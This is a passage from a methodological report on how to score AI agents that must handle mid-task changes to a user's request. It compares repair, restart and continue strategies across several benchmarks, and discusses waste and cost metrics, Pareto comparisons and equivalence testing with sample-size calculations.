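Repairing outperformed continuing by the most when the user narrowed the specification, for example by setting a budget limit. Zhai and colleagues explain that earlier actions had broken the new limit, so an agent that continued could not meet it.

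Restarting scored higher than repairing for every kind of revision except additions. The difference was largest for withdrawals, at 0.52 points. Zhai and colleagues call withdrawals the easiest kind for all methods, because the agent only has to send a cancellation notice. But in their results, repairing scored 2.94 on withdrawals and full information scored 4.94, a larger gap than for any other kind. A possible explanation is that a repairing agent keeps drafts that still contain the withdrawn requirement, but the published results don't test this.

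### Figures that do not fit together

The waste figures have a more basic problem than their two competing definitions. The planned scenarios put the revision right after step 9, so a restart should discard about nine actions. The reported average is 11.41, and it ranges from 9.7 for additions to 15.5 for priority changes, although the type of revision shouldn't affect how much the agent does before receiving it.

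DeepSeek-V3 may have taken more actions than planned before its first email. That can't explain the 17 wasted actions counted in the barbecue run, which had only nine earlier actions. The count may include actions that undid earlier ones or steps that the agent repeated after restarting, but neither is an earlier action that the system discarded.

This error, if it is one, doesn't overturn the main result. If restarting discarded nine actions per run, it would still discard about 11.5 times as many as repairing. However, the ratio depends mostly on when the specification changes. The revision arrives immediately after the conflicting action, so the repair rule has only one action to discard, while a restart also discards everything before it. Doubling the amount of preparation would roughly double the ratio, even if the agent behaved the same way.

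The simulated runs with different timings, described earlier, show the opposite effect. Restarting wasted 10.9 times as many actions as repairing when the revision came just after the first hard-to-undo action, 5.2 times as many when it came about 90% of the way through, and 3.7 times as many when it came after the last hard-to-undo action (ratios calculated for this report). The advantage of repairing shrinks as the agent does more after the conflicting action, because the repair rule discards that later work too.

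Several breakdowns can't be averages of the same runs as the main table. In the breakdown by scenario, ignoring the revision scored 2.06 for events, 2.16 for travel and 2.16 for reports, so its overall average can't be the 1.99 in the main table. In the breakdown by tool mix, continuing scored at least 2.78 with one mix and at least 2.92 with the other three. It could average 2.78 overall, as in the main table, only if almost every run used the first mix, which contradicts the design and doesn't match the other methods' averages.

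The breakdown by kind of revision does reproduce the headline quality scores for all five methods, if additions, narrowings and replacements had 36 runs each and the other two kinds had 18 each. Those run counts are this report's inference. This match makes the table above more trustworthy than the other two breakdowns, which include the comparison of 3.70 and 3.93 for the mix with only tools whose actions can be undone.

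That mix raises another question, because StreamBench delivers the revision after the first compensable or irreversible action, and an agent with only undoable tools can never take one. The revision must have arrived some other way, since restarting still discarded an average of four actions, but the paper doesn't explain how. Zhai and colleagues link to a repository for their code and data. The simplest way to settle these questions would be to recalculate the averages from records of the individual runs.

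### DynaRev's six strategies

Zhang and colleagues tested handling methods on a more recent model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, using a subset of DynaRev's web tasks. Whenever a revision arrived, the harness could do three things:

- rewrite all the instructions so far as one complete request, or leave them as separate messages
- clear the agent's interaction history, or keep it
- reset the browser, or leave it on the current page.

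They did not test resetting the browser while keeping the history, which left six strategies. Each had a limit of 100 steps for the whole task. The score is the average share of constraints satisfied.

| Instructions | History | Browser | Score | Steps | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Kept | Kept | 0.647 | 50.3 | 806.7 |
| Rewritten | Kept | Kept | 0.718 | 44.9 | 658.8 |
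| Separate | Cleared | Kept | 0.648 | 53.6 | 667.2 |
| Rewritten | Cleared | Kept | 0.663 | 52.8 | 673.4 |
| Separate | Cleared | Reset | 0.586 | 59.7 | 691.7 |
| Rewritten | Cleared | Reset | 0.525 | 61.5 | 843.6 |

In the first row, the agent simply continues. Rewriting the instructions alone gave the best score, with fewer steps and tokens. Under the rewriting prompt, a model must preserve every active requirement, replace only those that conflict with a later message, and leave any conditions unresolved. For example, if the user asks for a daytime flight, then nonstop flights only, then an overnight flight instead, the agent sees a single request for a nonstop overnight flight and doesn't have to work out which earlier instructions still apply.

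A similar method also helped on IntentFlux, the benchmark of changing conversations. Zhang and colleagues tested StateForge, which keeps an explicit record of the active requirements before the model answers. It raised the average score on their general test set from 0.367 to 0.467, still less than half the maximum. The two results support each other because they come from different kinds of task.

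In DynaRev, rewriting the request raised the score by 0.071 when the agent kept its history and by 0.015 when the harness had cleared the history, but lowered it by 0.061 when the harness had also reset the browser. It isn't clear why a tidier request would hurt after a reset, and the drop may be partly chance. It is safer to conclude that rewriting helped an agent that could carry on with its work.

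The table also separates the effects of losing the history and losing the browser's state. Clearing the history alone barely changed the score, probably because the current page still showed the agent much of what it had done. Resetting the browser as well lowered the score by 0.062 with separate instructions and by 0.138 with rewritten ones. With separate instructions, losing the browser's state therefore accounts for essentially all of the harm from restarting.

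The experiment compares ways of continuing and restarting. None of the six strategies is a repair in the sense used by Zhai and colleagues, because the harness never checks earlier actions for conflicts or compensates for them. The experiment therefore does not show whether a repair would have done better than rewriting.

### Why the two studies disagree about restarting

Restarting raised quality by 0.39 points out of 5 compared with continuing in StreamBench, but lowered the share of constraints satisfied from 0.647 to 0.586 in DynaRev. The studies differ in several ways that could explain these opposite results.

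The two benchmarks' results may differ because their revisions make different amounts of earlier work outdated. StreamBench revisions always contradict something the agent has just done. Restarting corrects the mistake and removes outdated drafts, while continuing may leave both in place. In DynaRev, many tasks only add requirements, and much of the work is searching. If a user adds that flights must be nonstop, the list of flights the agent has already found is still useful. StreamBench's own results fit this explanation, since restarting did worse than continuing when the revision was an addition.

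Work is harder to repeat in some environments than in others. StreamBench's agent calls simulated tools, so it can repeat a venue search with one call. An agent operating a real website may have to open the page, fill in a form, set the filters and scroll through the results again, and a browser reset undoes all of these steps.

**How often the agent restarted.** StreamBench's main experiment has one revision per run, while DynaRev's tasks average about two. In DynaRev, the reset strategies apply to each revision the agent receives, so it may have repeated the same navigation several times by the last one.

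All the strategies in DynaRev share a limit of 100 steps, and a restart doesn't give back the steps the agent has already used. Zhang and colleagues describe a failed run in which a browser reset forced the agent to repeat work until it reached the limit. Step limits also affected StreamBench. When only 25% of the tools were read-only or exactly undoable, restarting scored 2.67 and repairing 2.92, and Zhai and colleagues say that restarted runs did not always finish in time. The similar overall scores for restarting and repairing may therefore combine gains in some conditions with losses in others.

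A third experiment tested restarting without a step limit. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, gave agents 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of requirements. When an agent submitted its work, it learned only the first requirement it had failed. It could then keep working, or restart from the original files with notes from its earlier attempts. A run ended only when the agent completed the task or failed the same requirement five times in a row.

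Under these conditions, both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini completed more tasks by restarting than by continuing. Continuing stopped helping early because stuck agents made little further progress from the same state. The best method let the agent choose an earlier point to return to, restored both its context and its files to that point, and added a summary of what had gone wrong.

The requirements in this experiment stayed the same, so the restarts followed failed attempts instead of revisions. That makes restarting look better than it would after most revisions, because a failed attempt is a reason to doubt the earlier work and a new requirement often isn't. The harness could restore files exactly but, as Zhuang and colleagues note, it couldn't undo network requests or calls to outside services, so their results don't cover restarts after an agent has sent an email or booked a venue.

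To find out which of these differences matters most, an evaluator could fork runs when the specification changes, then restart some copies with a fresh step limit and others with only the remaining steps. If the fresh limit removed the harm, the lost steps would be the main cause. If agents with the fresh limit still did worse, the cause would more likely be the loss of useful work that they couldn't easily recreate.

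## Reading quality and waste together

In StreamBench, restarting gave slightly better results than repairing but discarded far more work. The choice between them depends on how much the user values output quality relative to avoiding waste. A method that does better on both measures is preferable whatever the user's priorities, so a comparison should start by checking for one.

### Pareto dominance

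One method Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier. Switching between two methods on the frontier improves one measure but worsens another.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting agents' accuracy and cost this way. In its experiments on programming problems, no elaborate agent was significantly more accurate than a simple strategy of retrying after failed tests, yet one cost over 50 times as much. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) labels the Pareto-optimal agents on each of its benchmarks.

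The table applies the definition to StreamBench's average scores. It leaves out the full-information run, which dominates every other method but which no agent could achieve during a real task.

| Method | Quality (1 to 5) | Earlier actions discarded | Methods that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | None |
| Repair | 3.07 | 0.78 | None |
| Checkpoint every five steps | 2.96 | 3.35 | Repair |
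| LangGraph-style interrupt | 2.90 | 0.74 | None |
| Continue | 2.78 | 0 | None |
| Ignore | 1.99 | 0 | Continue |

By Zhai and colleagues' averages, their repair method dominates only the five-step checkpoint, although they write that it "dominates every non-Oracle method". Restarting produced better results, and the LangGraph-style method discarded slightly less work.

Repairing could never have dominated continuing or ignoring. Those two methods always have zero waste, because neither has a procedure for discarding work. A method that discards even one action has more waste than they do, however much better its results are.

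The LangGraph-style method is on the frontier only because it discarded 0.04 fewer actions per run than repairing, or about 6 fewer over 144 runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can mix two methods at random. A system that repaired in 95% of runs and continued in the rest would discard 0.74 actions per run on average, the same as the LangGraph-style method, with an expected quality of 3.06 instead of 2.90 (this report's calculation). On these figures, there is no reason to choose the LangGraph-style method.

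An evaluator could treat small differences as ties, as Zhai and colleagues do when they say that repairing matches the quality of restarting. This is reasonable if the evaluator decides in advance how large a difference must be to matter, for both quality and waste.

Averages over all revisions also hide cases where the ordering changes. When the user added a requirement, continuing scored 3.63 and discarded nothing, while repairing scored 3.60 and discarded 0.8 actions, so continuing dominated repairing. In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 4.5, ignoring the user scored 2.08 with no waste, and repairing scored 2.07 with 1.00 discarded action. Zhai and colleagues say that repairing dominated ignoring in this test, but their averages show the reverse. The 0.01 difference in quality is too small to be meaningful by itself, but there is no sign that repairing improved on ignoring the user.

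### What a low waste count can hide

An agent can avoid waste by leaving outdated work in place. Zou and colleagues describe a case in which the user asks an agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then adds that the journey starts from a place called Randyland. The agent may acknowledge the message but leave the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reports times for the wrong journey. In a successful run, the agent changes the starting point and recalculates the route, discarding the old one, so a measure of discarded work alone would favor the failed run.

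In StreamBench, output quality seems to vary more when agents continue, leaving work in place, than when they repair it. Both approaches had a median quality score of 3, but the middle half of the scores ranged from 2 to 4 for continuing and from 3 to 4 for repairing. Continuing also sometimes earned a 5, which repairing never did.

A slow agent that has achieved little by the change point has little work to discard. Suppose the event planner spends its first nine actions repeatedly reading the guests' calendars. When the user asks for a barbecue, the agent has nothing to discard, but it also has no caterers, budget or guest list.

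The same problem affects work after the change point. Zhai and colleagues divide each run into wasted and "productive" steps, where "productive" in practice means any step the system didn't discard. The repairing agent took 26.8 productive steps and the restarting agent took 18.8. They report about 35 productive steps per wasted step for repairing and 1.6 for restarting, and argue that users experience this ratio as responsiveness. But the full-information run completed the task in 18.0 steps, so many of the repairing agent's productive steps were probably unnecessary. By this measure, an agent that ignores the user has 22.9 productive steps and no wasted ones, so its ratio is infinite.

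**Token use.** Restarting discarded more actions than repairing but used fewer tokens. The token totals include those used by the judge model and by the checks for conflicts between earlier actions and the revision. The judge is part of the experiment, so its tokens should not count toward either method. Repairing does require the conflict checks, but they probably add few tokens, since continuing requires no such checks and used slightly more tokens than repairing. Restarting more likely used fewer tokens because it empties the context, which an agent rereads at every step.

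The choice of unit changes which methods dominate which, as this report's comparison of the published averages shows.

| Cost measure | Methods that repairing dominates | Methods that dominate repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier actions discarded | Checkpoint | None |
| Total steps | Checkpoint, LangGraph-style, continue | None |
| Tokens (five methods only) | Continue | Restart |

Token totals are themselves an unreliable guide to money. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per run as Claude Opus 4.6 but cost a ninth as much. Prices also differ within a run. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, calculate the cost of a model call as:

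C = (I − R − W)p_I + R·p_R + W·p_W + O·p_O

I is the total number of input tokens, R is the number the provider reads from a cache of earlier input, W is the number it writes to the cache, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the corresponding price. One run had a published cost of $489.29 but a recalculated cost of $41.76, and the discrepancy was traced to the accounting for cached tokens. Cached tokens matter for revisions because repairing and restarting keep different amounts of earlier context. An evaluator should therefore report the four token counts separately so that readers can apply current prices.

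### Ratios with a small denominator

StreamBench's headline figure of 14.6 is 11.41 divided by 0.78, a denominator so small that a few actions can change the ratio considerably. The repair method discarded an average of 0.78 actions per run, or about 112 over 144 runs. If its conflict check had missed ten more outdated emails, it would have discarded 102 actions and the ratio would have risen to 16.1, even though ten more runs would have ended with an uncorrected email. If it had discarded exactly one action in every run, the ratio would have been 11.4. The ratio relative to continuing is undefined because continuing discards no actions.

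Ratios can also rank cases differently from the number of actions saved. When the user narrowed the specification, restarting discarded 10.4 actions and repairing discarded 0.7, so the ratio was 14.9 and repairing saved 9.7 actions. When the user replaced a requirement, restarting discarded 10.8 and repairing 0.8, so the ratio was lower (13.5) but repairing saved more actions (10.0). The ratios are also imprecise because the figures are rounded, and the first could be anywhere from 13.8 to 16.1.

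The absolute difference is easier to interpret: repairing discarded 10.6 fewer actions per run than restarting. The ratio of 14.6 is correct, but on its own it could easily suggest that repairing made the whole task many times faster, when the saving in total steps was small. (The ratios and differences here are this report's calculations.)

### InterruptBench's success curves and outcome groups

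InterruptBench measures how soon an agent succeeds after a revision and how much the whole run costs, but it doesn't count discarded actions. Zou and colleagues tested six models on 165 tasks across a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a system for managing shop content, and a map. Automatic checks determine whether the agent's answer, the page it reached or the state of the website is correct.

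The success rate within k actions of the revision is:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

Here N is the number of tasks and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the revision to succeed on task i. The term 1[τᵢ ≤ k] is 1 if the agent succeeds within k actions and 0 otherwise. When the user added a detail, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Most of the successes came within the first 10 actions, so allowing more helped little.

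The curve improves on a single average because it keeps failed runs in the denominator and lets readers look up the result at whatever number of actions they would allow. However, it starts at the revision, so it doesn't penalise an agent for working slowly before then.

In a separate test, the user sent up to three messages, each with information the agent needed. Opus succeeded on 21.2% of tasks after one message and 41.8% after three, while Mistral Large 3 improved only from 11.5% to 13.9%. An agent that received only one message was missing part of the request, so these gains don't show that interruptions are harmless.

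To measure efficiency, Zou and colleagues pair each interrupted run with a run of the same task without the message and score both against the final request. This gives four groups, shown here for the tests in which the user added a detail.

| Run without the message | Run with the message | Tasks per model, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 9 to 21 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 27 to 70 |
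| Succeeds | Fails | 1 to 5 |
| Fails | Fails | 73 to 124 |

The next table gives the average cost of the run with the message minus the cost of the run without it. We calculated the success rates from the group sizes.

| Model | Success with the message | Extra actions, all tasks | Extra output tokens, all tasks | Tasks where both runs succeed | Extra actions on those tasks | Extra output tokens on those tasks |
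|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.2% | −0.99 | +138 | 21 | −1.86 | +159 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.2% | +0.82 | +671 | 18 | −3.89 | −897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.2% | −0.04 | +1,699 | 11 | −1.73 | −188 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.7% | +0.15 | +186 | 14 | −3.50 | −78 |
| Qwen3 | 26.7% | +0.39 | +38 | 12 | −2.92 | −218 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21.8% | −0.50 | +89 | 9 | −0.56 | +6 |

The message barely changed the number of actions, with average differences from −0.99 to +0.82, but it increased output tokens by 38 to 1,699. Haiku took about the same number of actions with the message but produced 44% more output tokens, probably because it reasoned longer before acting. These token counts exclude input, such as the web pages and history that the model reads at each step.

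None of the differences measures waste directly, because the agent in the comparison run doesn't have full information. It works on a vaguer, mistaken or stricter request, which may take more or less work than the final one. When the user withdrew a constraint, all six models took fewer actions with the message, by 1.7 to 8.1 on average, probably because the agents without the message kept trying to meet the withdrawn constraint.

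Zou and colleagues also misread one of their results. They say that weaker models needed extra effort to turn a failure into a success, and cite 6.67 extra actions and 1,808 extra tokens for Haiku. Those figures come from the three tasks on which Haiku succeeded without the message and failed with it. On the 52 tasks on which Haiku failed without the message and succeeded with it, it took 2.31 fewer actions and wrote 331 more tokens with the message.

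### Comparing costs only where agents succeed

One way to control for the quality of the results is to compare token use only on tasks where both runs succeed. In InterruptBench, this changes Haiku's extra output from +1,699 tokens to −188. However, the comparison covers only 9 to 21 tasks per model, and the tasks differ between models.

They are also unusual tasks, because an agent that succeeds in both runs has found the right answer without receiving the user's message. It had little need to adapt, so these tasks are poor for measuring how much extra work adapting takes.

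The choice of tasks can reverse a comparison between models. In a made-up example, two models attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, and the evaluator counts their extra actions after the specification changes.

| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average over successful runs | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds with 5 extra actions | Fails after 20 | 5.0 | 12.5 |
| B | Succeeds with 3 extra actions | Succeeds with 12 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

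Model B does less extra work on every task, but it looks worse when only successful runs are counted because it also solves the hard tasks. Comparing only the tasks that both models solve would correct this, giving 5 actions for A and 3 for B. In InterruptBench, this would leave at most 9 of the 165 tasks and would still exclude the failures.

Failed runs matter because someone has to pay for them and wait for them. The tasks on which Haiku failed in both runs account for 93% of its extra output tokens. For Sonnet, four tasks that it failed only after receiving the message account for 31% (both figures are this report's calculations). A summary of only successful runs would omit these tokens, but averaging over every run would make an agent that gives up immediately look efficient.

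Dividing cost by the success rate deals with both problems. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of a correct solution as:

v = C / R

The average cost of a correct solution is C/R, where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct solution costs $4 on average. If the model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. *Efficient Agents* (2025) applies the same measure to agents.

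We calculated a similar figure for InterruptBench tasks in which the user added a detail, dividing each model's average number of actions or output tokens by its success rate. Opus needed 18 actions per success and Qwen3 needed 51, the most of any model. But Qwen3 needed the fewest output tokens per success, about 1,260 compared with 3,215 for Opus. The ranking therefore depends on whether we count actions or tokens, even when failures are included.

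The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable when a model retries a mathematics problem, but not when an agent has emailed the wrong proposal to a client, because the next attempt can't start from the same situation. Evaluators therefore need to record separately any outdated effects that failed attempts leave behind.

### Combined scores

A single score for quality and cost makes it easy to rank agents, but it has to fix an exchange rate between the two. In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues define cost-aware efficiency as:

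CE = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(1 − cᵢ/B)

As before, qᵢ is the share of constraints met on task i. The cost of the run is cᵢ, and B is the maximum cost considered. When cost is measured in steps, this report sets B to the 100-step limit. An agent that meets every constraint in 40 steps then scores 0.6, as does one that meets 75% of them in 20 steps.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.477 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 0.482, although GPT met 59.8% of the constraints on average and DeepSeek met 69.8%. GPT's runs averaged 24.9 steps and DeepSeek's averaged 43.0. The formula can be rearranged to show how the near tie comes about:

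CE = q̄(1 − c̄/B)

Here q̄ is the average share of constraints met, and c̄ is the average cost, with each run weighted by its share of constraints met. The published figures imply a weighted cost of about 31 steps for DeepSeek and 20 for GPT. GPT's saving of 11 steps therefore cancelled out nearly all of DeepSeek's 10-point lead in constraints met. A user who wants a correct booking and can wait a few more minutes would probably not accept that trade-off.

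The exchange rate depends on B. If B were 200 and the runs stayed the same, the scores would be about 0.59 for DeepSeek and 0.54 for GPT. Scoring by tokens also separates the two models, with 0.637 for DeepSeek and 0.554 for GPT.

Zhang and colleagues show that the score equals the area under a curve of total quality against step budget, divided by N × B. The curve's height at a budget of b steps is the sum of qᵢ over all runs that took at most b steps. A run that took cᵢ steps adds qᵢ to the height at every budget from cᵢ to B, and so adds qᵢ(B − cᵢ) to the area. The score therefore averages over all budgets from 0 to B, and a budget of 5 steps counts as much as one of 95. GPT's curve rises quickly and then levels off, while DeepSeek's keeps rising. The full curves would let users compare the agents at their own budget.

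Researchers in robot navigation have used a combined score for years. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path it took. A robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, as does one that takes the shortest path when it succeeds but fails half the time. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls SPL a key metric, but lists it alongside separate measures of success and path length.

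For an agent, the number of actions in a good full-information run could replace the shortest path. In the event-planning example, that run takes 15 actions, repairing takes 20 and restarting takes 28. Repairing would score 0.75 and restarting 0.54, while continuing and ignoring would score zero because they fail. But no agent could score 1 if the revision had already made some of its work useless. Using the shortest route that includes the work done before the change point would fix this, but the score would no longer penalise slow work before the revision.

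*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several problems with SPL that also apply to agents. A robot that stops just short of its goal scores zero, the same as one that never moves. Turning in place doesn't lower the score because it adds nothing to the path length, much as long reasoning doesn't lower an agent's score when an evaluator counts only actions. Scores from tasks with very different shortest-path lengths aren't comparable, because a small detour lowers the score more on a short path.

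| Score | Exchange rate | Effect of the cost of a completely failed run |
|---|---|---|
| DynaRev's cost-aware efficiency | With B = 100, each step costs a fully successful run 0.01 | None |
| SPL | Doubling the shortest path is as bad as failing half the time | None |
| Cost per success | Halving the success rate is as bad as doubling the cost | Raises the score, which is worse |

A complete failure gets zero on both DynaRev's score and SPL, whether the agent stopped after 5 steps or used all 100. Neither score can therefore replace a separate record of how many steps failed runs use.

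### A reporting table

A results table should report quality, waste and cost separately for each kind of revision. Averages should include every run, and the evaluator should decide what counts as a failure before seeing the results. Giving the measured values for both methods lets readers calculate differences as well as ratios.

The table below uses StreamBench's results for repairing and restarting, with repairing first in each cell. A dash marks a figure missing from the published tables. The token totals include the judge's tokens, which a future study should count separately.

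| Measure | Addition | Narrowing | Replacement | Withdrawal | Change of priority | All revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 3.60 / 3.34 | 2.72 / 2.93 | 2.93 / 3.08 | 2.94 / 3.46 | 3.11 / 3.22 | 3.07 / 3.17 |
| Failed runs | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Runs that reached the step limit | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Earlier actions discarded | 0.8 / 9.7 | 0.7 / 10.4 | 0.8 / 10.8 | 0.9 / 14.1 | 0.9 / 15.5 | 0.78 / 11.41 |
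| Compensating and undoing actions | – | – | – | – | – | 0.78 / 3.44 |
| Repeats of work that was still valid | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Corrections still outstanding | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Total steps | – | – | – | – | – | 27.6 / 30.2 |
| Tokens (thousands) | – | – | – | – | – | 136.8 / 116.6 |

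## Statistical uncertainty when two methods are compared

Zhai and colleagues found that repairing scored 0.11 points lower than restarting on the five-point quality scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.27 to +0.05. (If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.) Because the interval includes zero, they call the two methods statistically indistinguishable and conclude that repairing matches the quality of restarting.

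But the interval also includes a loss of a quarter point, the average loss if one run in four scored a full point lower. That is nearly as large as the 0.29-point advantage of repairing over continuing in StreamBench's main results.

In a small experiment, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two methods perform equally, because the test often misses real differences. With only 10 runs per method and StreamBench's spread of scores, a test would miss a true difference of half a point about three times in four (this report's calculation).

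### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To support a claim of equal quality, an evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. Let Δ be the true average score for repairing minus that for restarting, and let ε be the margin. The two possible claims are:

equivalence: −ε < Δ < ε

non-inferiority: Δ > −ε

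A non-inferiority test suits the claim about repairing better than an equivalence test does, since nobody would object if repairing turned out to be superior. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margin. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends the stricter 95% interval.

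For StreamBench, the 90% interval is about −0.24 to +0.02 by this report's calculation. Repairing fails both tests with a margin of 0.2 and passes both with a margin of 0.25. If the evaluator uses the 95% interval instead, it also fails with a margin of 0.25. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing these numbers could get either result.

This is why the guidance requires the margin to be set in advance. *PRISM* (2026) reports an equivalence test whose margin a reviewer suggested after the results were known, and labels the test exploratory for that reason. Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For StreamBench that margin would be about 0.24, and readers could decide whether a loss of that size matters to them.

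A common rule of thumb sets the margin at half a standard deviation. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) mentions this rule, which would have given 0.44 on its five-point scale, but uses a stricter margin of 0.25. In StreamBench, half a standard deviation is 0.43, which is more than restarting's lead of 0.39 over continuing, so a margin that wide could make continuing count as equivalent to restarting. Even with a margin of 0.2, repairing could lose about half of that lead and still be within the margin.

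A difference can also be statistically detectable and still fall within the margin. The audio study's 90% interval ran from +0.002 to +0.229, which excludes zero but lies inside the ±0.25 margin.

StreamBench's main claim is about both output quality and wasted actions. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* defines an efficiency gain as a non-inferior outcome with a clear reduction in at least one resource. StreamBench's reduction in discarded actions is clear, with a 95% interval of 9.15 to 10.89 actions. Whether its output quality is non-inferior depends on the non-inferiority margin.

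### How many runs the test needs

The power of a test is its probability of confirming a claim that is true. For an equivalence test on two independent groups whose true averages are equal, the number of runs needed per method is approximately:

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / ε²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% error rate, and z₂ is 1.282 for 80% power. With StreamBench's standard deviation of 0.86 and a margin of 0.2, this gives 2 × 0.86² × 2.927² / 0.2², or about 320 runs per method. The main experiment had 144, so even if the methods were exactly equal, the test would have only about a 26% chance of confirming that they are equivalent.

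A non-inferiority test needs fewer runs, about 230. But both figures assume that the methods are truly equal. If restarting is really better by 0.1 points, as the main averages suggest, showing that repairing is within 0.2 points would take about 915 runs per method. (These are this report's calculations.)

### Runs of the same scenario

These sample sizes also assume independent runs, but StreamBench has only three scenarios. If one method happens to suit travel planning, it will do better on most of the travel runs, and repeating that scenario won't show whether it does better on other tasks.

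The intraclass correlation measures how much runs of one scenario resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between scenarios. With n runs in total and m runs per scenario:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

effective number of runs = n / design effect

StreamBench has 144 runs per method, or 48 per scenario if they are evenly divided. Zhai and colleagues don't report the intraclass correlation. If it is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35, and the 144 runs carry about as much information as 43 independent ones. The table shows how this effective sample size changes with the assumed correlation.

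| Assumed intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Maximum with three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 144 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 1.47 | 98 | 300 |
| 0.05 | 3.35 | 43 | 60 |
| 0.30 | 15.10 | 10 | 10 |

The effective number of independent runs cannot exceed the number of scenarios divided by the intraclass correlation. Even at a correlation of 0.01, repeating the same three scenarios could never provide the equivalent of 320 independent runs. Adding scenarios requires far fewer total runs than repeating existing ones. At a correlation of 0.05, an evaluator could reach the equivalent of 320 independent runs with 47 scenarios run 10 times each, or 470 runs per method. With 48 runs of each scenario, the evaluator would need 23 scenarios and 1,104 runs per method.

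When both methods face the same scenarios, a scenario that is equally hard for both doesn't affect the difference between them. The correlation that still matters comes from a method doing unusually well or badly in a particular scenario. In StreamBench's breakdown by scenario, repairing minus restarting was −0.02 for events, +0.02 for travel and −0.10 for reports. These differences are encouragingly similar, but chance alone would typically shift each one by about 0.18, and the breakdown doesn't match the main table. Three differences are also too few to estimate how much the difference might vary in the next scenario.

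Clustering can greatly increase the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found intraclass correlations of 0.304 to 0.774 for repeated runs of individual questions in GAIA. These correlations are for exact repeats, so they are probably too high for StreamBench's broader scenarios, which include different revisions and tools.

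The number of scenarios also limits how far the results generalize. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second needs a wider interval because the benchmark could have contained other questions. StreamBench's runs can measure performance fairly precisely on its own three scenarios, but all three have the same structure, so they are not a random sample of the tasks people give agents.

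### Repeated scores from a judge model

The judge scores each StreamBench run three times, and Zhai and colleagues average the three scores into one. Counting each score as a separate run would turn 144 runs into 432, and the experiment would wrongly appear to exceed the 320 runs it needs. Scoring the same emails and bookings again does not show what the agent would do in another run.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated judges with consistent biases and found that tests on their raw scores often detected differences that didn't exist. For 1-to-5 scores, the risk was highest when standard measures of agreement between the judge and people were about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually consider excellent. Arawjo recommends having people score a random sample of the outputs, estimating the judge's error from that sample and using the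 estimate to correct the comparison. The accompanying software requires at least 15 human scores.

A judge that overlooks uncorrected emails will give similar scores to a method that corrects them and one that doesn't, making the methods look equivalent. Before claiming equivalence, an evaluator should therefore check that the judge can detect a difference known to exist. StreamBench's judge did distinguish ignoring the revision from the other methods, but that difference is much larger than the one between repairing and restarting.

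### Paired comparisons

In a paired comparison, both methods attempt the same tasks and the evaluator analyses the difference on each task. This removes variation that affects both methods equally. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.5, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 160 pairs, compared with 320 runs per method in an unpaired design.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the benefit of pairing with a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models need to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference, but by only 8 for a paired test. Averaging repeated answers as well reduces the paired test's threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

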